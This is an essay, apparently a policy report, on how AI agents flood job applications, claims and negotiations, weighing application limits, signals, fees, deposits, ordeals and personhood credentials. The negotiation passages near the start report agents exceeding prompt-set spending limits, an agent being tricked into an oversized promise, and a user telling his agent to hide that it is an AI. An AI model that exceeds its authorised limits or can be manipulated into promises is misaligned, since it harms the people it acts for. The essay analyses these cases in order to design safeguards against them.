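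Whether a company may refuse to deal with a customer's agent should depend largely on what the customer is asking for. If Dana is legally entitled to a credit, the company still owes it to her even if it refuses to talk to her agent, and it should have to offer another route that is just as quick. If she is asking for a favour, it is harder to argue that the company must negotiate with software. Slowing an agent down matters less than slowing a person down, unless the delay makes the claim miss a deadline. A rule that pauses the deadline when the first request arrives would prevent that.

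### Rules that could help

Models sometimes ignore a spending limit set in a prompt. Even o3, the strongest negotiator overall in Zhu's experiment, went over budget 2.7 per cent of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so nearly 12 per cent of the time. A separate program that compares the final figure with the limit can block such deals even if the agent has agreed to them. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check of this kind for weaker models. For payments, Bansal and colleagues describe a protocol from Google that uses cryptographically signed "mandates", which could give a seller proof of what the user authorised.

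A company shouldn't automatically be excused from keeping its agent's promise because the promise exceeded an internal limit. If the agent promises a customer $90, the customer has no way of knowing that it was only allowed to give $80. The tribunal that made Air Canada honour its chatbot's mistake took a similar view. An exception for obvious errors would still make sense, so that nobody could trick an agent into promising $9,000 and then demand the money.

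Requiring agents to disclose that they are AI would let each side take suitable precautions, such as ignoring emotional appeals, which software can produce endlessly. Some users would rather not disclose this. In a test case in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a man selling a used Honda tells his agent to keep his $12,000 minimum secret and not to mention that it is an AI. A disclosure rule would require the agent to say it is an AI but should still let it keep the minimum secret. The rule probably shouldn't require the agent to name its model, because a company could use that information to exploit the model's tendencies. Companies with enough experience may be able to guess the model anyway.

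Requiring agents to exchange only numbers would limit persuasion and trickery, but it wouldn't be neutral between buyers and sellers. When Liang and Xu removed conversation from the negotiations, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent with GPT-5-mini, while results with two of Google's models shifted towards the seller.

For routine claims, a standard offer could make bargaining unnecessary. Suppose 1,000 customers had the same outage as Dana, and all of them would accept $40. The 300 with patient agents get $61 each and the 700 without get $46, which costs the company $50,500. If it paid everyone $50 automatically, it would spend $500 less and save the cost of negotiating. The 700 would gain $4 each and the 300 would lose $11 each. The company would have to refuse requests for more, or agents would start bargaining again. Customers with unusual losses, such as someone who couldn't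 work for ten days, would still need a way to ask for more.

Larger or less routine disputes need records. Both sides could keep the messages, the times and the final terms, with the terms in fixed fields that software can check. These fields need clear definitions, because Liang and Xu found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini entered the price per unit instead of the total payment. Dana's $40 minimum should stay out of any record the company can see. A regulator that could compare the credits different customers received for the same outage could find out whether people with weaker agents, or none, were getting less. Those customers are unlikely to discover this themselves.

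## Limits on the number of applications

Even when all the letters read alike, an employer can learn something from a person's decision to apply, but only if applying for one job means giving up the chance to apply for another. A limit on applications creates that trade-off even when writing a letter takes no effort.

Suppose 100 people are looking for work and ten employers have one vacancy each. Every vacancy suits a different ten people. Without a limit, everyone applies for every job, so each employer gets 100 applications, ten from suitable people. An employer that can't tell which applicants are suitable has a one-in-ten chance of picking one who is. If each person may apply only once and knows which job suits them, each employer gets ten applications, all from suitable people.

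The limit helps employers choose only because applicants know something about which jobs suit them. If applicants pick the right job 60 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of each employer's applicants are suitable. If they have no idea which job suits them, the share stays at 10 per cent and the limit only saves reading time.

People who can send only a few applications have to consider their chances, so they may skip the job they want most because it seems out of reach. Their applications therefore reflect both their interest in a job and how well they think they fit it. A limit also changes which agents are most useful to applicants. Writing speed matters most when someone can send 300 applications, but someone who can send only five needs an agent that is good at finding the right jobs.

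### A model of congestion

Limits can help even when applicants know nothing about which jobs would suit them. *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021) models a market in which every applicant is equally likely to suit any job. Applicants choose how many applications to send, each at a small cost. When a vacancy closes, the employer checks applicants one at a time, also at a cost, and offers the job to the first suitable person. If that person has already taken another job, the employer resumes checking.

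If a job is worth 1, each application costs c and leads to an offer with probability p, someone who sends m applications on average can expect to gain

1 − e^(−mp) − cm.

Suppose each application has an independent chance p of producing an offer, and sending one costs a fraction c of what an offer is worth. An applicant who needs only one offer then does best by sending about ln(p/c)/p applications. With p at 0.01 and c at 0.005, that is about 69. Applicants don't take into account that each application they send lowers p for everyone else.

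The table applies the model's equations to two invented markets. A job is worth 100 to an applicant, and a hire is worth 100 to an employer. Each application costs 0.5, each check costs 15, and half of all applicants are suitable for any given job. The figures are average gains after costs.

| Limit per person | 200 applicants per 100 jobs: applicants | 200 applicants per 100 jobs: employers | 80 applicants per 100 jobs: applicants | 80 applicants per 100 jobs: employers |
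|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 58 | 83 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 58 | 88 | 10 |
| 5 | 46 | 57 | 77 | 26 |
| 1 | 28 | 37 | 34 | 18 |

In the crowded market, applicants send 69 applications each without a limit and spend 35 each on applying. With a limit of 10 applications, they spend 5 each. Half of them get a job in either case. The limit makes little difference to employers, because they stop reading applications once they have hired someone.

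In the market with too few applicants, each person sends about 26 applications when there is no limit, and 70 per cent of employers' offers go to people who have already taken another job. An employer has to check almost seven people per hire, which costs as much as the hire is worth, so about a fifth of employers give up without reading any applications. A limit of 10 applications per person leaves both applicants and employers better off. Arnosti and colleagues prove that a limit that benefits both sides always exists when employers are giving up for this reason.

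In that market, a limit of 5 is still better for employers than no limit, but it is worse for applicants, because a fifth of them don't find a job. A limit of 1 is too tight in both markets. Even with two applicants for every job, 43 per cent of vacancies go unfilled, because too few suitable people happen to apply for them.

In the model, employers don't always gain from a limit. When there are enough applicants, any limit that actually restricts them leaves employers worse off, though often only slightly. Today's market for graduate jobs, with hundreds of applications per opening, looks more like this crowded case, which suggests that limits would mainly help applicants. But the model probably understates what employers would gain. In the model, employers hire the first suitable person they find, whereas real employers often want the best applicant and read more applications to find them.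 The model also leaves out the benefit in the opening example, where people apply for the jobs that suit them.

Limits can have mixed effects when applicants differ in ability. Arnosti and colleagues find that a limit sometimes restricts only weaker applicants, who would otherwise apply more widely, which raises the average quality of the pool. In other cases it restricts only stronger applicants, and the reduced competition attracts weaker people who had not applied before.

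### A test in Toulouse

The best field evidence on limits comes from 129 applicants to seven master's programmes at the Toulouse School of Economics in 2013. Magnac and He (2020), in *Application Costs and Congestion in Matching Markets*, asked each applicant to submit a list of programmes under each of three sets of rules. The first set no limit, the second allowed at most four applications, and the third required a motivation letter for each application after the third. Applicants knew that the school would actually use one of the three sets of rules, so they had a reason to take each seriously.

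With no restrictions, programmes received an average of 75 applications. The limit of four cut that by 13, and the letters cut it by 16. Neither significantly reduced match quality. Simulations suggested that limits of five or six would also do no harm, but that very tight limits would leave more people without a place and create more cases where an applicant and a programme would have preferred each other to what they got.

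This was an easy case, because people applied to only about four programmes each on average without restrictions, and 85 per cent got their first choice under all three sets of rules. A limit that took jobseekers from 200 applications to 20 would have a much larger effect, good or bad. The letters would deter hardly anyone today, since an applicant agent can write them in seconds, but a limit of four would still restrict how many applications people could send.

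### Rationed signals of interest

A gentler option is to let people apply as widely as they like but limit how many jobs they can mark as the ones they care about most. The American Economic Association (AEA) has done this since 2006 for economists seeking their first academic post. According to the AEA's *Signaling for Interviews in the Economics Job Market*, candidates could signal interest to up to two employers between 10 November and 1 December 2026, and the association planned to pass on the signals two days later.

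The need for limits on applications arose long before AI. *The Job Market for New Economists* (Coles, Cawley and colleagues, 2010) reports that candidates applied to an average of 80 employers. The head of one recruiting committee admitted that in 2005 it had filled all its interview slots from the first half of the pile and left several hundred applications unread. Employers also avoided candidates who seemed too good to accept an offer, and 83 per cent of the departments that responded to a survey said their students sometimes missed out on interviews for this reason.

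A candidate can write "you are my first choice" to 80 employers, but the AEA limits how many signals each candidate can send. The candidates' choices suggest that they used these signals to convey something their CVs didn't. Of the 21 employers that received the most signals from 2006 to 2009, ten were in or around Boston, New York or Washington, and only seven were economics departments ranked in the top 21. Many candidates seem to have been telling less prestigious departments that they really wanted to live in the area, perhaps because a partner worked nearby.

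*Preference Signaling in Matching Markets* (Coles, Kushnir and Niederle, 2010) gives an example with two firms and two workers. Each firm makes one offer. Preferences are random, and each firm and worker knows only its own. Without signals, each firm makes an offer to its favourite worker. Half the time both firms choose the same worker, so the average number of matches is 1.5. If each worker can first signal to one firm, and firms make offers to workers who signal to them, the average rises to 1.75.

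Workers always gain in this example, but firms may not. Suppose a first choice is worth 100 to either side. Without signals, a firm's average result is 75. Signals raise it to 82.5 if a second choice is worth 80, but lower it to 67.5 if a second choice is worth only 20, because firms hire workers who are keen on them instead of the workers they prefer. A firm can't avoid this loss by ignoring signals on its own, since the worker it prefers will probably have an offer from the other firm, which she likes better.

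Signals can also reduce the number of matches. Kushnir's *Harmful Signaling in Matching Markets* studies markets where nearly all workers have the same well-known preferences. Firms can already predict fairly well who will accept which offer. A signal from a worker with unusual preferences gives some firms information that others lack, which can disrupt how firms coordinate their offers. Signals are therefore most useful where employers can't guess what applicants want.

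Applicants for US medical residencies, the hospital posts in which new doctors train, can also signal interest in a limited number of programmes. The number depends on the specialty, and orthopaedic surgery has allowed 30. With that many, a popular programme may receive enough signals to fill its interview list and ignore applicants who didn't send it one, so the limit on signals works much like a limit on applications. *Limiting congestion by limiting applications, or making them costly* (2022) reports that formal limits on residency applications were under discussion at the time.

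### What Greenhouse's figure shows

Greenhouse has brought the idea to ordinary jobs with "My Dream Job", a feature that lets a candidate flag one application a month. *AI-kapprustning på arbetsmarknaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports that candidates have flagged nearly half a million applications and that employers hire these applicants at about five times the rate of others.

Applicants' choice of which jobs to flag could explain why flagged applications succeed five times as often as others. Suppose a woman sends 50 applications in a month. Forty-nine have a 0.4 per cent chance each, and she flags the other, which has a 2 per cent chance because the job suits her well. If everyone does the same, flagged applications succeed five times as often even if no recruiter sees the flag. People may also put more work into the application they flag, or choose an employer where they know someone.

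The figure is useful to recruiters whatever its cause, because it suggests that flagged applicants are worth reading first. If people send 50 applications a month and flag one, an opening with 250 applications will have about five flagged ones on average, few enough for a person to read properly. The figure is much less useful to applicants. Some may gain from having their applications read earlier, but when there is only one job, this lowers the chances of applicants who flagged a different one. Even among flagged applications, only about 1 in 50 may succeed.

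Greenhouse could measure the effect of the flag itself by hiding it from recruiters on a random sample of applications. The economists who designed the AEA's system considered a similar experiment, in which candidates would send three signals and the association would delete one at random. Many colleagues thought this was inappropriate in a real job market, and it might also have made the remaining signals less credible. A candidate who had used her only flag of the month would likewise object to having it hidden.

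### Limits already in use

OpenAI's limit of five applications per person in six months is probably the best-known limit set by a single employer. It gives people a reason to choose among the company's vacancies, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures on whether its applicants are more suitable as a result.

Freelancer.com limits bids across its whole marketplace. According to *Signaling in the Age of AI*, free members could make 6 bids a month in 2023, while those paying $4.99 could make 50 and those paying $8.95 could make 100. Jobs in the two categories studied still attracted an average of 50.8 bids. The average bidder made about 20 bids in those categories over eight months, although a very active minority made most of the bids. Many members could therefore bid much more often without reaching their limit. Limits this high mainly restrain the most active users. Selling larger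 allowances also makes bids a weaker signal, because a high number of bids may reflect willingness to pay for a subscription.

In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six proposals per calendar year in response to AI-written proposals. NIH said in its notice that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 in a single round, though few researchers had been submitting more than six a year. The limit protects reviewers from the few who submit very large numbers of proposals and from others who might have started to. It probably doesn't make most researchers choose more carefully among their ideas, because they weren't going to exceed the limit anyway.

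### Who could set the limit

A limit at one employer has little effect on the total number of applications. Someone who sends one application to each of 300 companies would be unaffected even if all of them adopted OpenAI's rule. A company with hundreds of vacancies can stop people from applying for all of them, but it can't make them choose between it and its competitors. The NIH is in a stronger position because medical researchers have few other funders of its size.

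A job platform can limit how many applications each person sends across many employers, which gives people a reason to choose between companies. LinkedIn has tested daily limits on one-click applications. But jobseekers use several platforms, and the first platform to impose a strict limit may lose users to the others. A platform also has to recognise when one person is using several accounts, or people can get around the limit.

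A company that provides an applicant agent can see what its users send on every platform. It could limit each user to 20 applications a month and tell employers so, which might make those applications more credible. But a rival can advertise unlimited applications, and users can subscribe to both services. If the leading providers agreed on a common limit, competition authorities might question it, since the providers would be agreeing to sell less of their product.

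In Arnosti's model, employers waste effort on people who have already taken a job. An applicant agent could reduce this waste by withdrawing all of its user's remaining applications as soon as she accepts an offer. Few people do this by hand after sending 200 applications, but an agent has a record of every one. Providers could make withdrawal the default without putting their customers at a disadvantage.

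A legal limit on how many jobs a person may apply for could cover everyone, but it would seriously restrict people who need work. It would also be hard to reconcile with benefit systems that require unemployed people to show they are applying. A more modest step would be to let claimants meet those requirements with a few well-chosen applications.

A limit that is the same for everyone is hardest on people whose applications rarely succeed. With ten applications, someone who has a 5 per cent chance each time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one offer, while someone with a 1 per cent chance has less than 10 per cent. These chances should improve when everybody else sends fewer applications, but people with little experience or a poor idea of what employers want may still waste more of their ten. An exception for people who have been looking for a long time would help them, but employers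 would then learn less from receiving an application.

Limits make little sense for refunds and insurance appeals. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses twelve claims has twelve valid appeals, and a limit of ten shouldn't let the insurer ignore two of them.

### Central matching

A market could also replace separate applications with a single list from each person. A central system would then match people to jobs using *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962.

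The system first proposes each applicant to the top job on their list. Each employer provisionally keeps the candidate it ranks highest and rejects the rest, and the system proposes those people to the next job on their lists. An employer can replace the candidate it is holding with a later one it prefers. The matches become final when no proposals remain. No applicant and employer will then both prefer each other to their own matches.

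Applicants can rank jobs honestly, because putting a long shot first doesn't reduce their chances at the second job on the list. A limit lacks this advantage, because a long shot uses up one of the permitted applications. Magnac and He note that more people gain from misreporting their preferences as the permitted list gets shorter.

Few job markets work this way, partly because ranking hundreds of vacancies is tedious. At one minute each, 1,000 vacancies would take almost 17 hours. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make such rankings practical by working from people's ordinary descriptions of what they want. An agent might also infer preferences that its user hasn't mentioned. If someone says pay matters most but keeps rejecting well-paid jobs with long commutes, the agent can ask whether to move nearer jobs up the list.

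Central matching also requires employers to rank candidates. If everyone lists every job, employers have just as many candidates to assess, using the same AI-polished materials. All three sets of rules in Toulouse used deferred acceptance, and the limit of four still reduced the number of applications that programmes had to read. US residencies also use a central match, but hospitals interview candidates before the match, so new doctors still compete for interviews by applying widely.

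The system also needs many jobs to be available at once, with pay and conditions settled in advance, and employers and applicants both have to accept the result. Most vacancies open whenever someone leaves, and few employers would wait three months for the next round. Graduate schemes fit better, because many large employers recruit once a year for similar posts that start at about the same time. A group of these employers could set up a joint match and let each graduate list ten schemes. An independent organisation would need to run it, because an employer that could see the lists would know which graduates had no better option.

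## Fees, deposits and other costs of applying

A fee lets an applicant send an eleventh application if she thinks it is worth the money, whereas a limit of ten would block it even if it would have been her best. But a $10 fee is a much greater burden for some applicants than for others.

### Whom a fee deters

An application costs its sender c for certain and brings a benefit worth V with probability p. On average the sender gains

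pV − c,

so applying makes sense only if p times V is greater than c. Take a job worth $5,000 more to the applicant than her next-best option. If she has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting it, an application is worth up to $5 to her. If she has a 2 per cent chance, it is worth up to $100. When an agent can apply for a few cents, it makes sense to apply in both cases. A $10 fee deters her only if her chance is 0.1 per cent.

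Suppose the vacancy attracts 30 well-suited people, each with a 2 per cent chance of being hired, and 400 poorly suited ones, each with a 0.1 per cent chance. The employer then has a 60 per cent chance of hiring someone well suited. With a $10 fee, the 400 stay away and each of the 30 now has a 3.3 per cent chance, which is worth $167. After paying the fee, each is $57 better off than before. The employer reads 30 applications instead of 430 and is certain to hire someone well suited. It also receives $300 in fees, whereas no one received the hours that applicants used to spend on letters.

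The right fee depends on how much the job is worth. If it were worth $50,000, a 0.1 per cent chance of getting it would be worth $50, and a $10 fee wouldn't deter anyone in this example. For a fee to work, applicants also need a rough idea of their chances, because unsuitable people who are overconfident will pay it.

### Applicants who can't spare $10

Suppose ten of the 30 well-suited people are short of money. Paying $10 this week would make them miss a bill, which would hurt them as much as losing $300 once they had a job. A 3.3 per cent chance is worth only $167, so they don't apply. Their absence improves everyone else's chances, so some of the poorly suited people who can afford the fee start applying again. More of them do so until their chance falls to 0.2 per cent, at which point an application is worth exactly $10.

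| | No fee | $10 fee that everyone can spare | $10 fee that ten well-suited people can't spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-suited applicants | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Poorly suited applicants | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| Chance that the employer hires someone well suited | 60% | 100% | 80% |

The fee has replaced ten good applicants with 100 worse ones who have more money. The employer is still better off than it was without a fee, and it may never notice the problem because it has no record of people who didn't apply.

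An applicant with a 2 per cent chance each time needs 50 applications on average to get an offer, which would cost $500 in fees at $10 each, and many applicants have no wage. Employers could waive the fee for people on low incomes, but they would have to either ask for proof, which means more paperwork, or take applicants at their word, in which case many who could pay would ask for the waiver too.

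### Deposits, rising fees and charges for success

A gatekeeper can also make its charges depend on how people apply. The table compares someone who sends five careful applications with someone whose agent sends 300 automatic ones. It assumes that the employer keeps the deposit for 5 per cent of the careful applications and 90 per cent of the automatic ones, that running a computer costs $1 a day, and that the agent costs 2 cents per application.

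| Charge for each application | Five careful applications | 300 automatic applications |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $10 | $50 | $3,000 |
| Deposit of $50 | $12.50 on average | $13,500 on average |
| Fee that starts at zero and rises by $2 each time | $20 | $89,700 |
| Six-minute puzzle for the applicant's computer | 2 cents | $1.25 |
| Form that takes a person an hour | 5 hours | $6 for the agent |

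*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes a similar deposit for email. A stranger who wants to reach someone puts up an *attention bond*, in an amount the recipient chooses. After reading the message, the recipient can keep the money or return it. Senders know what is in their messages, so the bond would most discourage those who expect to waste the recipient's time.

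A deposit can also get an application read. If reading one costs a manager $3 of her time and is worth $1 to her on average, she would rather delete it. But if she can keep a $5 deposit whenever an application wastes her time, she has a reason to read it. Loder and colleagues show that deposits can therefore sometimes do better than a perfect filter, which would block every message the recipient didn't want, however valuable it was to the sender.

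The recipient's right to keep the money is also the scheme's main weakness. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients may misrepresent what they want to profit from senders. An employer could advertise a job it didn't intend to fill, collect $50 from each of 1,000 people and declare them all unserious. The blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice predicted that attention bonds would be a constant source of fraud. An independent organisation could hold the deposits instead and return them to everyone who met the advertised minimum requirements and turned up if invited to an interview. If it also kept the forfeited deposits, employers couldn't profit from rejecting people, but they wouldn't be paid for their reading time either.

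A deposit costs careful applicants less than a flat fee on average, but it requires more cash up front. Five applications tie up $250, perhaps for weeks. The company that provides an applicant agent could pay its customers' deposits, which would give it a reason to stop them from applying for unsuitable jobs. But it might also turn away customers whose unusual careers made them seem risky.

A fee that rises with each application is cheap for people who apply to a few places but soon becomes prohibitive for everyone else, so it works much like a limit on applications. IJCAI, a large AI conference, adopted a simple version for 2026, charging $100 per paper but waiving the fee if none of the authors had submitted another. Such fees are hard to enforce because applicants can use false identities. If the first application is free and each later one costs $2 more than the last, someone who splits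 300 applications evenly among 60 false identities pays $1,200 instead of $89,700.

Charging for each application works better than charging for membership. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment in which email postage made people send fewer messages and choose recipients more carefully. A price per message reduced the number of messages more than a flat access fee did. However, recipients didn't treat the postage as a sign that a message was valuable.

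Freelancer.com's subscriptions are closer to a flat charge, because each extra bid cost nothing until the monthly allowance ran out. A worker who used all 50 bids in the $4.99 plan paid about 10 cents per bid. If winning a job leaves a worker $50 better off, the average 0.44 per cent chance of an offer is worth 22 cents. Even a charge of 10 cents on each bid would therefore deter only people with less than about half the average chance. Upwork, a rival site, makes freelancers spend tokens on each proposal, so each extra bid has a cost.

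Paid access can also attract the wrong people. When Yahoo and AOL planned to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes, Van Alstyne predicted in BU Today's *How to Kill Spam Dead in Its Tracks* that deceptive email would decrease but advertising would increase, because companies that could afford the fee would get through. An employer that charged applicants to guarantee their applications were read might likewise get fewer fake candidates but more unsuitable ones who could pay.

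Charging only successful applicants avoids taking money from people who get nothing in return. But it hardly deters long shots, since someone with a 0.1 per cent chance of having to pay $10 would pay 1 cent on average. It can still move people from crowded options to less crowded ones. *Discrete Choice under Congestion* (Bhattacharya and Makiranta, 2026) shows this in a simulation of the University of Cambridge, where applicants choose one college and their chances depend partly on how many others choose it. The study estimated applicants' preferences from the choices of 25,325 people in six subjects between 2013 and 2017, then simulated a rent increase of £100 a week at two popular colleges, King's and Trinity.

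In the simulation, fewer people apply to those two colleges and the remaining applicants have a better chance, while some other colleges become more crowded. The median man loses the equivalent of £98.27 in weekly rent, and the median woman gains £27.59. Nearly three-quarters of men but no more than a quarter of women are worse off. Bhattacharya and Makiranta can't attribute the difference to a single cause. Part of it arises because men's choices responded less to rent, so compensating them for the same disappointment takes a larger rent cut.

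Cambridge hasn't tried such an increase, and the results depend on the model's assumptions about how people would respond to it. The results also exclude any benefit from spending the extra rent. Still, the simulation shows that a charge on crowded options can help one group and hurt another. By comparison, assigning applicants to colleges at random made both men and women worse off, because it took away their choice without adding places.

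### Payment in computation

Computer scientists have tried to deter bulk senders without charging money. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a sender's computer solve a puzzle for each email, because they didn't want people to pay the price of a postage stamp to write to a friend. A few seconds of computing would hardly bother someone who sends one email, but it would add up for someone who sends a million.

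The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many must not reduce the work each one takes. One example uses modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 7, then 3 is a square root of 2, because 3 times 3 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. If the fixed number is a prime about 300 digits long, the sender's computer needs roughly a thousand multiplications to find a square root, and the recipient's computer can check the answer with one. The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient's address, so the sender can't reuse an old solution.

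It is hard to find a proof-of-work puzzle that stops spammers without stopping other people. Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day to run. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, the spammer had to send 20,000 emails a day to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would limit the computer to about that number, since there are 86,400 seconds in a day. But spammers had previously charged up to 0.1 cents per email. If the price returned to that level, the limit would have to be about 2,000 emails a day, which requires a 43.2-second puzzle.

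Spammers can also use hijacked computers. Laurie and Clayton calculated that if spammers controlled a million of them, cutting spam to 1 per cent of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. The average machine sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, but some sent far more, and many people switched on their computers only shortly before sending email. In data on about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, a 43-second puzzle would have inconvenienced about 5 per cent of legitimate users, and the 346-second puzzle about 13 per cent.

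A job application is worth far more than an email advertisement, so a computational puzzle would have to be much more expensive to deter it. If running a machine costs $1 a day, a puzzle would have to take ten days to cost as much as a $10 fee. Someone with an old phone might wait months, while an automatic application service could rent faster machines. The puzzle also wastes electricity, whereas a fee gives the money to someone else.

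### Ordeals and paperwork

A gatekeeper can also require people to spend their own time applying. In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that tedious procedures, which they called *ordeals*, could help direct public benefits to the people who needed them. The time is wasted, but the procedure can still be worthwhile if it discourages people who don't need the benefit.

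Suppose a food parcel is worth $100 to someone in need and $40 to someone who is better off. Collecting it takes a morning, which costs the first person $30 in lost time and the second $80. Only the person in need will go. This is Spence's condition for a signal, applied to need instead of ability. But the ordeal works only if the lost time costs less for the people it is meant to help. It excludes someone in need who would lose a day's pay, can't leave a child alone or is too ill to queue.

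When paperwork is meant to deter people who don't need the help, an applicant agent weakens the deterrent by completing the form for a few cents, so better-off people who have agents apply too. Making the form longer doesn't solve this. If the office replaces a four-page form with a forty-page one, the agent needs a few more cents of computing, while someone without an agent needs a day. The form then selects people who have agents, who aren't necessarily the people in need.

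The burdens of applying also include finding out about a benefit and the stress of repeated refusals. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, describe how agents can also reduce these burdens by telling people what they are entitled to, explaining the rules and chasing replies. An office therefore can't rely on the tedium of applying to keep demand within its budget.

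An ordeal still works if people have to turn up in person, because an agent can't do that for them. But travelling is hardest for people who are disabled or live far away. If the office has to see people anyway, it would do better to use the meeting to check whether they qualify than to make them queue.

### How governments have responded to surges

Schmitz and colleagues looked for surges in demand for government services in 12 countries and found 84 cases in 11 of them. They included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. In 87 per cent of cases, people had used language models to write text and usually handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90 per cent of cases and more numerous in 60 per cent. Some letters in German social court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages.

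The study can't show how much of the growth AI caused. Only 25 cases had figures for volume over time, and in some of those, volume began rising before ChatGPT came out. But in 58 cases, government officials blamed AI.

Governments had added friction in 14 cases. For example, Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from certain internet addresses, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work quickly, because an office that already takes payments can raise a fee without rebuilding anything. They base this on earlier surges and didn't measure how well the responses worked in their 84 cases. Redesigning a service can take years, so an office that hasn't prepared may have to add friction.

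However, friction disproportionately deters people who are poor or uncomfortable with computers, including some with valid claims. A fee also doesn't shorten a 4,000-page letter, and may encourage people to put everything into one request. Charging for welfare applications is illegal in many jurisdictions.

For complaints and appeals, a fee refunded to claimants who win is less harmful than one the office always keeps. Suppose someone claims $50 and has to put up $10. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, she expects to receive $45 and lose $1. With a 10 per cent chance, she expects to receive $5 and lose $9, so she doesn't claim. If the $10 were never refunded, she wouldn't claim $8 that a company certainly owed her. But even a refundable fee excludes people who can't find $10 today, so the office would need to let them pay only if they lose.

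### Whether employers may charge applicants

Many laws restrict fees for job seekers. The International Labour Organization's 1997 convention on private employment agencies bars them from charging workers directly or indirectly, although it allows exceptions and binds only the countries that have ratified it. In Britain, the Employment Agencies Act 1973 bars agencies from charging people to find them work, with a few exceptions, such as for actors. California goes further and forbids employers to charge people for applying. That ban might be broad enough to cover a refundable deposit.

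There are good reasons for these laws. People who urgently need work are easy to exploit, and either a fee or a deposit would reward people for posting fake vacancies. A request for money is also a warning that a job offer may be a scam, and jobseekers would lose that warning if honest employers began to charge.

A platform could charge the companies that provide applicant agents instead. Shahidi and colleagues point to Cloudflare, which helps websites manage traffic and now lets them charge AI agents for access. The economic argument is that people who impose costs on others should pay for them. If a job site charged 50 cents for each application an agent sent, a $20 service that sent 1,000 would owe the site $500. It would have to raise its price or become much more selective.

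People who applied by hand would pay nothing, although they would spend the time an agent saves. Providers would presumably pass at least part of the charge on to their customers, so the charge might still break a law against charging jobseekers indirectly. The site would also need a reliable way to tell which applications came from agents, since a provider could avoid the charge by making its agents look like people.

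## Proof of personhood and agent identification

A charge on agents fails if they can pass for people. Applicants can also get around a per-person limit if they can pose as several people, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. A limit of five applications, a draw with one entry each and a fee that rises with every application all depend on recognising repeat applicants. A flat fee doesn't, because 300 applications cost the same under one name as under sixty.

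By the time a consulate checks passports or a new employee arrives for work, invented applicants may already have taken up places in a draw or a recruiter's reading time. To stop duplicates earlier, websites usually rely on email addresses, phone numbers or payment cards. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that none of these is scarce enough, since people can get virtual phone numbers and virtual cards. They cite a rough estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022.

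Some sites ask for a selfie with a driving licence. AI can now fake that picture, and an honest user has to hand over a name, an address and a date of birth just to show that she is one person.

### How a personhood credential works

A *personhood credential* is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has not enrolled twice with the same issuer, given without revealing who the person is. The issuer could be a government, a charity or a company. Suppose Maria wants to enter a ticket draw that allows one entry per person. In one version of the design that Adler and colleagues describe, the process has four steps:

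1. Maria shows the issuer evidence that she is a real person, such as a passport. The issuer checks that nobody has enrolled with that passport before, and records its number so that she can't enrol again.
2. Her phone creates two linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys, but doesn't record which passport it goes with. The private key stays on her phone.
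3. When Maria enters the draw, her phone sends the ticket seller a *zero-knowledge proof*. This convinces the seller that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which one. If the list has a million keys, she could be any of a million people.
4. Her phone also calculates a pseudonym from her private key and the seller's identity. The pseudonym is the same every time she visits that seller, so the seller can spot a second entry.

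A toy version of the last step uses the same remainder arithmetic as the email puzzles. Suppose Maria's private key is 6 and the fixed number is 23. The ticket seller's number is 5, so her phone raises 5 to the power of 6 to get 15,625, then divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 8. A job site's number is 7, and the same calculation gives 4. Maria's identifier is therefore always 8 at the ticket seller and 4 at the job site.

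These numbers are so small that anyone could find the private key by trying every possibility. Nobody knows a practical way to find it, or to tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same person, when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. The proof must also show that Maria's phone calculated the pseudonym from her real key, because otherwise she could invent a new pseudonym for every entry.

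Separate pseudonyms protect Maria's privacy, but they restrict what an application limit can cover. A job site can count her applications to all the employers it lists, but it can't add its count to another site's, so a limit of 20 on each becomes 40 for someone who uses both. The sites could share one pseudonym for each person, but then they could also combine everything else they knew about that person.

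This privacy matters less in hiring than in a ticket draw, a public consultation or online dating, because Maria's CV has her name on it anyway. In the other cases, the organiser may need to know only that each participant is a different person.

### What the issuer checks

The system works only as well as the issuer can detect people who try to enrol twice. Adler and colleagues compare three detection methods, which issuers can combine.

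| Evidence | How the issuer looks for duplicates | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | Checks whether anyone has already enrolled with it | Builds on checks that governments already do | About 850 million people have no official identity document |
| Body measurement, such as an iris scan | Compares the scan with earlier ones | Nearly everyone can provide one | Requires trustworthy scanners and sensitive data |
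| Vouching by other people | Looks for suspicious patterns in who vouches for whom | Needs neither a passport nor a scanner | One person may get vouched for in several social circles |

Passports suit this purpose well because many contain a chip with digitally signed data that software can check. Many American identity cards lack such a chip, so online checks often rely on a photo that someone could fake. Some governments have started to build on their own identity documents, and British Columbia already issues a credential similar to the one Adler and colleagues propose.

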